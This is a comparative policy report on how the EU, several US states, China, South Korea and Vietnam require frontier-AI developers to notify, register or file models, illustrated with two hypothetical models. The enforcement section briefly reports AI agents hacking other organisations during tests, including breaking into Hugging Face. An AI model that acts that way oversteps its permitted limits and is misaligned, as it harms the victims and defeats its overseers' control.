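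The Commission can make a second kind of designation, and may fine the provider, when a provider should have notified it of a model but did not. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so the provider cannot delay them by hiding the model. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start only once it informs the provider.

A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider an Annex XIII designation six months after it is made, and again six months after any refusal. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could first ask on 1 September.

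Designation could help with specialised models only if they count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's working test, a model counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. ESM3, a model for protein biology, does not meet this test. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission either read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that do many distinct tasks within one science. Revising the guidelines is tidier because it would tell other developers of biological models whether their models are covered, and the Commission could do it without any other institution's consent.

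### What follows a notice

The notice matters mainly because of the duties that come with it. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises those in Article 55. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse.

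These duties continue after release. The Commission expects a provider to assess risk throughout a model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The cybersecurity duty also covers the physical infrastructure that holds the model. Providers must also meet the Act's requirements for all general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source developers may be exempt from some of these requirements, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must still notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

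### The Code of Practice and the model report

The Act states these duties in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

Developers that follow the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send two main documents to the AI Office through EU SEND. The first is a framework that describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The second, the Safety and Security Model Report, describes a particular model, the risks the developer identified, the tests it ran, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model.

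The model report contains most of what an outsider might expect to find in the notice. An authority that received only Model A's notice would know that somebody was about to train a very large model, while the report would let it question the developer's judgement that the model was safe enough to sell. The Act requires the notice, but the report in this form comes from a voluntary code.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, as PPC Land reported when the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and are expected to send the AI Office their own account of how they will comply. These accounts may be hard to compare.

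### The separate database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates an EU database, separate from the list of models, for high-risk AI systems (Articles 49 and 71), such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or a university place. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the Act classes these systems by their intended use, but assesses systemic-risk models by their capabilities and potential impact. It compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a jet engine that could go into many different aircraft.

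If a company built a credit-scoring tool on Model A, the database entry would be for the tool. Model A's developer would still have to notify the Commission of the model, whether or not anyone used it for anything high-risk.

The database will matter little for now, because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to a summary on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, the Commission's proposal for those amendments also sought to lighten registration for providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk because it does only narrow or procedural tasks. Neither the postponement nor the proposal delays the notification of models.

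### How many models, and where is the list?

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published the list or disclosed how many notices it has received. Its July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, but did not link to a list of models.

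Anyone outside the Commission who wants to know whether a developer has notified a particular model has to ask the developer. The Commission can argue that its list of models with systemic risk is not late, because Article 52 sets no date for first publishing it. The article also protects trade secrets, which might include the existence of a model still in training.

The number of models above the compute threshold is probably growing quickly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

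The number of entries would depend on what counts as one model. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the research group AIAL, reports that OpenAI had published a summary of training content for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary may lawfully cover both if OpenAI built Sol on Luna, but AIAL could not tell whether it had. A public list would at least show how the Commission counts such models.

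### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules during their first year. Bertuzzi reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had shared information readily, while larger ones hesitated. The larger providers were also hesitant about the compulsory summary of training data.

Access to models was also a problem, and a notification duty evidently does not give officials priority access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, without obtaining access. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain has no comparable law.

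In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, and did so before telling the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Services Australia, by comparison, waited weeks for OpenAI's email. The EU's reporting duty may explain part of the difference, but both companies already had regular contact with the AI Office, and the officials did not say how soon after discovering the hacks the companies told them.

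The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when those are not enough. The AI Office was also to gain 38 staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report. The office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, which could help it find models that developers have not notified.

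The first formal requests for information went out within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right, since his firm represents model providers and he describes the requests firsthand.

One set of questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined the informal talks. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer further questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and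 Anthropic as two of them.

Accounts of these first months describe requests and meetings, but no fines or orders to withdraw a model. Access seems to have improved. In September a Commission spokesman said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the majority of the most advanced models and was testing them, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He did not say which models ENISA could not access.

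Critics had asked the Commission to move faster. Soares reports that an open letter from researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained of Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

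Washington is pressing the EU not to fine American companies. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The most capable models come mostly from American companies, so a fine under the AI Act would probably bring the same response.

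## What developers must file in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to tell the government about a frontier model. Three states have their own rules, and New York's come closest to a register. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers in New York must file a statement with a state office, pay a share of the office's costs and appear on a published list. California and Illinois rely more on documents that developers publish themselves.

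### New York's disclosure statement

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires the filing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the entire text, so older summaries can be out of date. For example, the law firm Jones Walker describes protections for employees who raise concerns, but the final Act has none.

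Only a "large frontier developer" must file. The amendments in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* define this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and whose corporate group earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current "disclosure statement" on file.

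The company's headquarters can be anywhere, but the model needs a connection to New York. Suppose a developer trains its first frontier model in Texas from February 2027 and starts selling it to New Yorkers on 1 September. The developer could probably wait until the end of August to file. If it trained the model in Buffalo instead, it would have to file before training began. A company that already sells another frontier model in New York has to be on file throughout.

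The statement goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department has told large developers to register by 1 January, when the law takes effect.

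### What the statement contains

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the filing section as it now stands in the state's business law, requires four things:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- a first, second and third contact, with their details.

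The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies. A private developer must name everyone who holds at least 5 per cent of it or has held that much in the past five years, and this list could be the most revealing part of its filing. A developer listed on a stock exchange must name only holders of 50 per cent or more, so many would name nobody. Legislators may have thought the extra detail unnecessary because American securities law already makes large shareholders in listed companies identify themselves.

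The contacts are the part most relevant to the Medicare incident, after which Australian officials spent days arranging a call with OpenAI's security team. In New York, each company will have to name three people to answer inquiries about the Act from DIGIT "or other governmental entities". The Act doesn't require any of them to work in security, so a company could name only lawyers.

New York registers developers rather than models, since nothing on the list concerns a model. An official who looked up Model A's developer would find its address and investors, but nothing to show that Model A exists, how much compute it took to train or when it goes on sale. DIGIT may be able to change this without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and another section lets DIGIT consider further reporting duties. It could try to add a list of models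 to the form, although a developer might argue that this goes beyond what legislators intended.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. A private lab that raises money often may therefore have to refile whenever a new investor's stake passes 5 per cent. The transfer rule is slightly odd, since the statement need not name the model.

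DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of their contacts. The public may also be able to get the disclosure statements on request, because the Act exempts incident reports and risk summaries from New York's freedom of information law but does not exempt disclosure statements. Only the general exceptions in that law would protect them.

### Who pays, and what happens to a developer that does not file

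The department divides the cost of administering the Act among registered developers in "pro rata shares", a phrase the Act does not define. Shares could be based on revenue or the number of models, or they could be equal. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, which covers computer systems and staff. If the department recovered all of that equally from ten developers, each would pay $1.04 million.

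A developer that operates without a current statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, and must also pay an amount equal to its unpaid share. A full year's penalty is $365,000. Model A's developer, with $2 billion in turnover, earns that in less than two hours. The penalty alone is too small to deter such a company, but staying off the list would save it no money, and it would be openly breaking the law in a state where it presumably wants customers.

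The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a document the Act requires, and this statement might be such a document. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register.

The penalty clause also has a drafting flaw. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably work out what legislators meant, but a company with good lawyers could dispute the meaning at length, so anyone who copies the clause should correct it.

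The Act creates a register with a fee. The register resembles a licence in that a company must file a statement before it can lawfully operate. But DIGIT has no power to reject a complete statement because the model looks dangerous, so careful and reckless developers would get the same entry. The Act also gives DIGIT no express power to remove a developer from the list.

### New York's other filings

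Most of what the state learns about models will come from other documents. Every large developer must publish on its website a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

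A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version. Every report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Many labs already publish such material in a "system card", a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, so the Act accepts one in place of a separate report.

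These reports come closer to a register of models than the official list does. Someone could use them to build a fairly complete table of released frontier models, but would have to search each company's website. Developers decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. They may also redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

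Large developers also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. This is the only regular filing from which the state could learn about a model before its release. The department's guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each quarter ends, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The Act requires only summaries, although WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the filings as quarterly assessments. DIGIT will see only what the developer chose to assess and summarise.

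DIGIT may pass these summaries to other "governmental entities". The Act doesn't specify whether these include foreign governments. If they do, an Australian regulator might obtain some summaries by asking DIGIT, but could not demand them.

WRFA reports that the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed in September, with more to follow. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks and will test advanced systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot examine unreleased models.

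### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act and requires the same public documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical. A developer can therefore write one set of documents for both states.

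California has no disclosure statement, list or fee. A company has to decide for itself whether the law applies and, if it does, start publishing. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal risk. As in New York, the summaries are due every three months by default. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, whereas in New York DIGIT has to agree to the change.

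California has no list of developers to check when a little-known company fails to publish a framework. New York's list would not automatically expose such a company, since a developer that fails to publish a framework may also ignore the duty to be listed, but a rival or customer could see that its name was missing.

Illinois has similar requirements under SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It also requires annual independent audits, from 2028, of whether companies comply. An auditor could compare a developer's framework with what its staff do, and neither of the other two states requires an outsider to check this. The value of the audits will depend on how much access the auditors get and how far they rely on the companies that pay them.

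California's AB 1405, a 2026 law, creates a register of AI auditors, not of AI systems. It might be useful to a state that, like Illinois, wants to require audits and has to decide who is fit to carry them out.

### What the two model developers would file

The table shows the main duties of Model A's developer, assuming that it does business in all three states.

| State | Document | When | What the public sees |
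|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Disclosure statement | Before operating in the state, then at least every two years | The developer's name on a list |
| New York and California | Safety framework | Review at least once a year | The framework, with any redactions |
| New York and California | Transparency report | At or before each release | The report, with any redactions |
| New York and California | Summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter, or on another schedule | Nothing |
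| New York and California | Report of a critical incident | Within 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | Anonymous totals in an annual state report |
| Illinois | Safety framework and incident reports | From January 2027 | The framework |
| Illinois | Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | Depends on the rules for publishing audits |

Model B's developer may have nothing to file. Training the model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold in New York and California, so it is not a frontier model under either state's law. The developer must still notify the Commission under the EU's AI Act.

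New York counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards a model's training total, so Model B would become a frontier model after another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Its developer would then have to publish the basic transparency report and report critical incidents. It would still not have to register, because its revenue of $100 million is a fifth of the threshold. A young, well-funded lab could train a model as large as Model A and stay off New York's list as long as its revenue stayed below the threshold.

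### The federal duty that lasted fifteen months

The federal government once required developers to file reports about the models themselves. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies were to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the models' results in adversarial tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

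In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter from developers that were training such a model or planned to do so within six months. Developers would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Under this rule, the government would have learned of Model A before training, as the Commission does in Europe, and learned more about it than New York's statement will disclose.

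The bureau never finalised the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence, so his successor could end the duty without Congress. New York's filing duty is more limited but harder to remove, because removing it would take a new state law, a federal law that overrides it, or a court ruling.

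### The federal position now

Congress has considered a much stronger scheme than any state's. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of models above 10^26 FLOP join a Department of Energy testing programme, and a company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill is closer to a licence than a register, though it would not require the department to approve each model. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

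Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes the tension between the RAISE Act and the Trump administration's preference for a single national law over differing state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state's law, so developers would be unwise to skip New York's deadline because of it.

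New York has partly prepared for a federal standard. DIGIT may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting if developers send it copies of their reports. This option does not cover the disclosure statement, so large developers would still have to register with the state unless Congress overrode that duty too.

Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of AI after the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections. This could mean hearings and demands for documents, which need no new law. A filing duty would be harder to pass, since Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

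For now, the main federal measure is an accord that Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored its commitments would not break the law. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

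## Filing duties in China, South Korea and Vietnam

China requires more of a developer before launch than the European Union or New York does. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot built on its own model must first submit it to officials, who test it and can reject it. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to report on their risk management. Vietnam requires suppliers to classify their own AI systems and notify a ministry of the result.

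### Which services China covers

China's filing duty comes from rules for generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider to assess the security of its service and file its algorithms if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, English translation carried by AGORA).

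The rules don't define that phrase. An earlier draft would have required an assessment before any generative AI service reached the public, but the final text narrowed this requirement (Library of Congress, 2023). The change probably makes little difference to general-purpose chatbots, since almost any of them can write a political slogan or a call to protest.

The duty depends on whether the public can use the service. It has no compute threshold, so it applies in the same way to Model A, Model B and a far smaller model. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese lab could therefore train a model larger than Model A and use it internally for a year without filing under these rules. The prototype behind the Medicare incident would have been exempt for the same reason.

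Draft Chinese rules on ethics reviews for AI research may partly close that gap. The industry ministry and other bodies consulted on them in August 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems, would need a second review by outside experts.

### Two kinds of filing and a lighter registration

Chinese companies deal with three procedures that have similar names.

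| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms that recommend or generate content and could influence public opinion | The national online filing system |
| Model filing | A public service built on the provider's own model | The provincial internet regulator, then the national one |
| Registration | An app or feature that calls a model already on file | The local internet regulator |

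Algorithm filing, the oldest of these duties, comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 (translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, lists news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and online shopping among the services the rules cover. Rules of January 2023 extended the filing duty to synthetic voices, images and virtual people, and to companies that supply the technology behind them.

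A provider files its algorithm within ten working days after its service starts. It gives its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the information it proposes to publish. The 2023 measures apply the same procedure to generative AI providers, and Article 17 sets no earlier date for filing. But officials also run a separate filing process for models, which takes place before launch.

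Registration is for businesses that use somebody else's model. If a travel company builds a public trip-planning assistant on a model that Alibaba has already filed, it registers the assistant with the local regulator without submitting a security assessment report. Officials then don't have to test the same model hundreds of times, but this approach relies on the travel company's changes not making the model behave much worse.

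### How a company files a model

The city government of Guangzhou sets out the procedure in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company contacts the internet regulator in its province and obtains a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial regulator checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
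4. The provincial regulator passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to begin the filing again.

The application contains a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. It also describes the training data and how the algorithm works. The company must supply some test accounts with its additional content filters on and others with them off. Officials can then see whether the model's output is acceptable without the filters, which a later update might weaken.

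The CAC publishes the names and numbers of services that have been successfully filed or registered. An app that is already online must show which of these services it uses, including the model's name and number, either prominently or on its product page. The public can therefore check an individual app against the CAC's list, but will not be able to do so with New York's list of developers.

### The test questions and pass marks

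The current national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in May 2026. The standard is only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but its stated purposes include supporting filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would be taking a considerable risk.

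The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Seventeen of the risks concern prohibited political or social content and discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14 need at least 20 each. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 for a second check, using keywords or a model that classifies answers as acceptable or unacceptable. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

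A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and assessors put at least 300 of each to the model. Of the questions asked, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its model decline every political question. It has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept, which is harder and gives the state more influence over what users read.

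The standard also applies to training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 per cent of a sample of 4,000 or more items must pass a manual check. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

A weakness of the model test, for anyone borrowing it, is that the 90 per cent mark applies to the answers as a whole, with no minimum for each risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on terrorism and still score 97.5 per cent if its other answers were all acceptable. Officials may be stricter in their own tests, but this standard doesn't require them to be.

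China's assessment mainly tests what a model says. The first group of risks opens with incitement to subvert the state and overthrow the socialist system. Others include pornography, discrimination, breach of copyright and damage to someone's reputation. The list does not include skill at hacking, help with biological weapons or a model's escape from human control, so an AI agent that could break into a government portal might pass easily. A question about making a pathogen might come under terrorism or national security, but the assessors would be checking whether the model gives a prohibited answer, not how much it could help a determined user.

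The standard calls for a new internal assessment after an important update, so the company does most of the checking once its service is public. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

### How many services are on file, and how long it takes

China had 1,245 generative AI services on file and 955 registered apps or features by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The end-of-2025 figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the August figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

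| Date | Services on file | Registered apps and features |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings rose by two-thirds. In September and October, 133 services completed a filing, or about two a day. ABC Color warns that these figures are not counts of models or companies. One company can file several services, and many of these are probably far less advanced than frontier models, so an Australian register limited to frontier models would be much shorter.

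The CAC's notice gives no waiting times. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial website and a weak source, estimates two to five months or more for algorithm filing, the simpler procedure. Apple's experience suggests that filing a model can take much longer. The company completed the filing of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, for iPhones on 8 July 2026. The filing number, given in IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, Apple waited almost 13 months. The article doesn't explain the number, and a foreign company with a politically sensitive product may not be typical.

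Apple's approval was also narrow. Its July filing covered phones, and it had to register the service for tablets and laptops in November (*Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator*, 2026). The Chinese list is therefore closer to a list of products than of models.

### Whether filing is really a licence

Scholars disagree about whether registration in China works like licensing, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only need to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan finds that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing.

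For a service built on the company's own model, Sheehan's description fits the procedure better. Officials test the service, can reject it because of how it behaves, and issue the number it needs to launch, which makes the filing a licence in the sense used here. The main argument against calling it one is formal. Article 23 of the 2023 measures deals separately with "administrative permits" that other laws may require, which suggests the drafters did not regard filing as a permit. The measures also list no grounds for refusing a filing. This leaves an applicant worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, where it could argue that it had met the criteria.

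Registration of an app built on a filed model works much more like an ordinary register. Zhang's account may fit these app registrations, or it may reflect a period when officials were more lenient.

Enforcement depends partly on private companies. App stores check that a service has complied before they list it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and the CAC may take down services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. In a notice quoted in Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), the store said that the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. It named a permit from the industry ministry, so the removals are better evidence of how app stores enforce Chinese law than of the effect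 of filing.

In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign that included action against unfiled models. According to Mondaq, local penalties for AI companies mostly concerned content or missing filings and registrations. Under the 2023 measures, officials begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault if no other law sets a penalty. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

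Officials can't easily penalise a company with no presence in China, so Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies use "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. In practice this means blocking them. Australia could copy the filing procedure fairly easily, but it has no comparable national system for blocking foreign websites, so it would need another way to make foreign developers comply.

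### South Korea's report to the ministry

The South Korean and Vietnamese laws leave much of their detail to decrees and notices, which ministers can change without a new statute. This section describes both laws as they stood when they took effect in early 2026.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by decree, initially 10^26 FLOP. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

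The ministry receives an account of how the company manages risk, which is more useful than the bare compute estimate the EU accepts. But the company does not need approval to release the system. The Act sets no date for the submission and leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice, so anyone who wants to copy the duty needs the notice as well.

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several size thresholds, such as total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly US$700 million) in the previous year. If Model A's developer had revenue of US$2 billion that year, it would need a representative. The representative submits the Article 32 results and is responsible for the company's dealings with the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own.

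The penalties under the Act are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about US$20,000) for offences such as failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. The ministry can't fine a company just for failing to submit its results. It would first have to investigate and issue an order, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed.

The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The duties have applied since January 2026, so a company that delays its submission is already in breach, even if it expects no fine before 2027.

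### Vietnam's notice through a state portal

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and, unlike South Korea's Article 32, doesn't depend on training compute.

Before a system goes into use, its supplier classifies it as high, medium or low risk. A system is high-risk if it could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, the public interest or national security. It is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

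The supplier of a medium-risk or high-risk system must keep a file supporting its classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a single online portal before use begins. Low-risk systems need no notice. As in any scheme based on self-classification, wrong classifications are hard to detect, because a supplier that wrongly chooses "low" sends the ministry nothing to check.

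High-risk systems also need an assessment of whether they meet the law's requirements. An outside body must certify a high-risk system before use if its type is on a list set by the Prime Minister. This certification works much like a licence, whereas a medium-risk chatbot needs only the notice. Suppliers of systems already in use when the law began generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

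### What each authority would learn about Model A

Suppose that Model A's developer wants to sell a general-purpose chatbot in all three countries.

| Country | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Documents, test results and working accounts for the Chinese version | Further filings if the service changes, and answers to inspectors |
| South Korea | Possibly the results of its risk management, depending on the ministry's notice | Those results, if not already submitted, and answers to any investigation |
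| Vietnam | The supplier's own risk classification, if medium or high | Reports of serious incidents |

China's regulator, the CAC, would learn the most, though perhaps not about Model A itself. Apple filed through a subsidiary in Shanghai and, with Alibaba's support, trained a language model specifically for the Chinese market. If Model A's developer did the same, the CAC would test that version and might learn little about the one sold elsewhere. The Guangzhou guide doesn't list training compute among the required information, so the developer could apply without disclosing that Model A is unusually large.

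Of the three countries, only South Korea would require the developer to file a report because of Model A's size. The ministry there would receive no Article 32 report on Model B, which is below the threshold. China and Vietnam would treat chatbots built on either model in much the same way.

All three governments would probably not know about Model A while it was in training. China's duty applies only when there is a public service, and Vietnam's only when a system is about to enter use. South Korea's compute test could in principle cover an unreleased model, but the Act applies to companies that develop AI and provide it to others, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report a model before providing it to anyone.

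## Deciding which models and companies are covered

In November ministers said the new protections would apply to frontier AI companies, but they did not define the term. The bill's drafters will have to decide what triggers the duties, at what stage of a model's life they begin, who is responsible for a model that somebody else has modified, and what connection to Australia brings a foreign developer under the law.

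### The thresholds used elsewhere

| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
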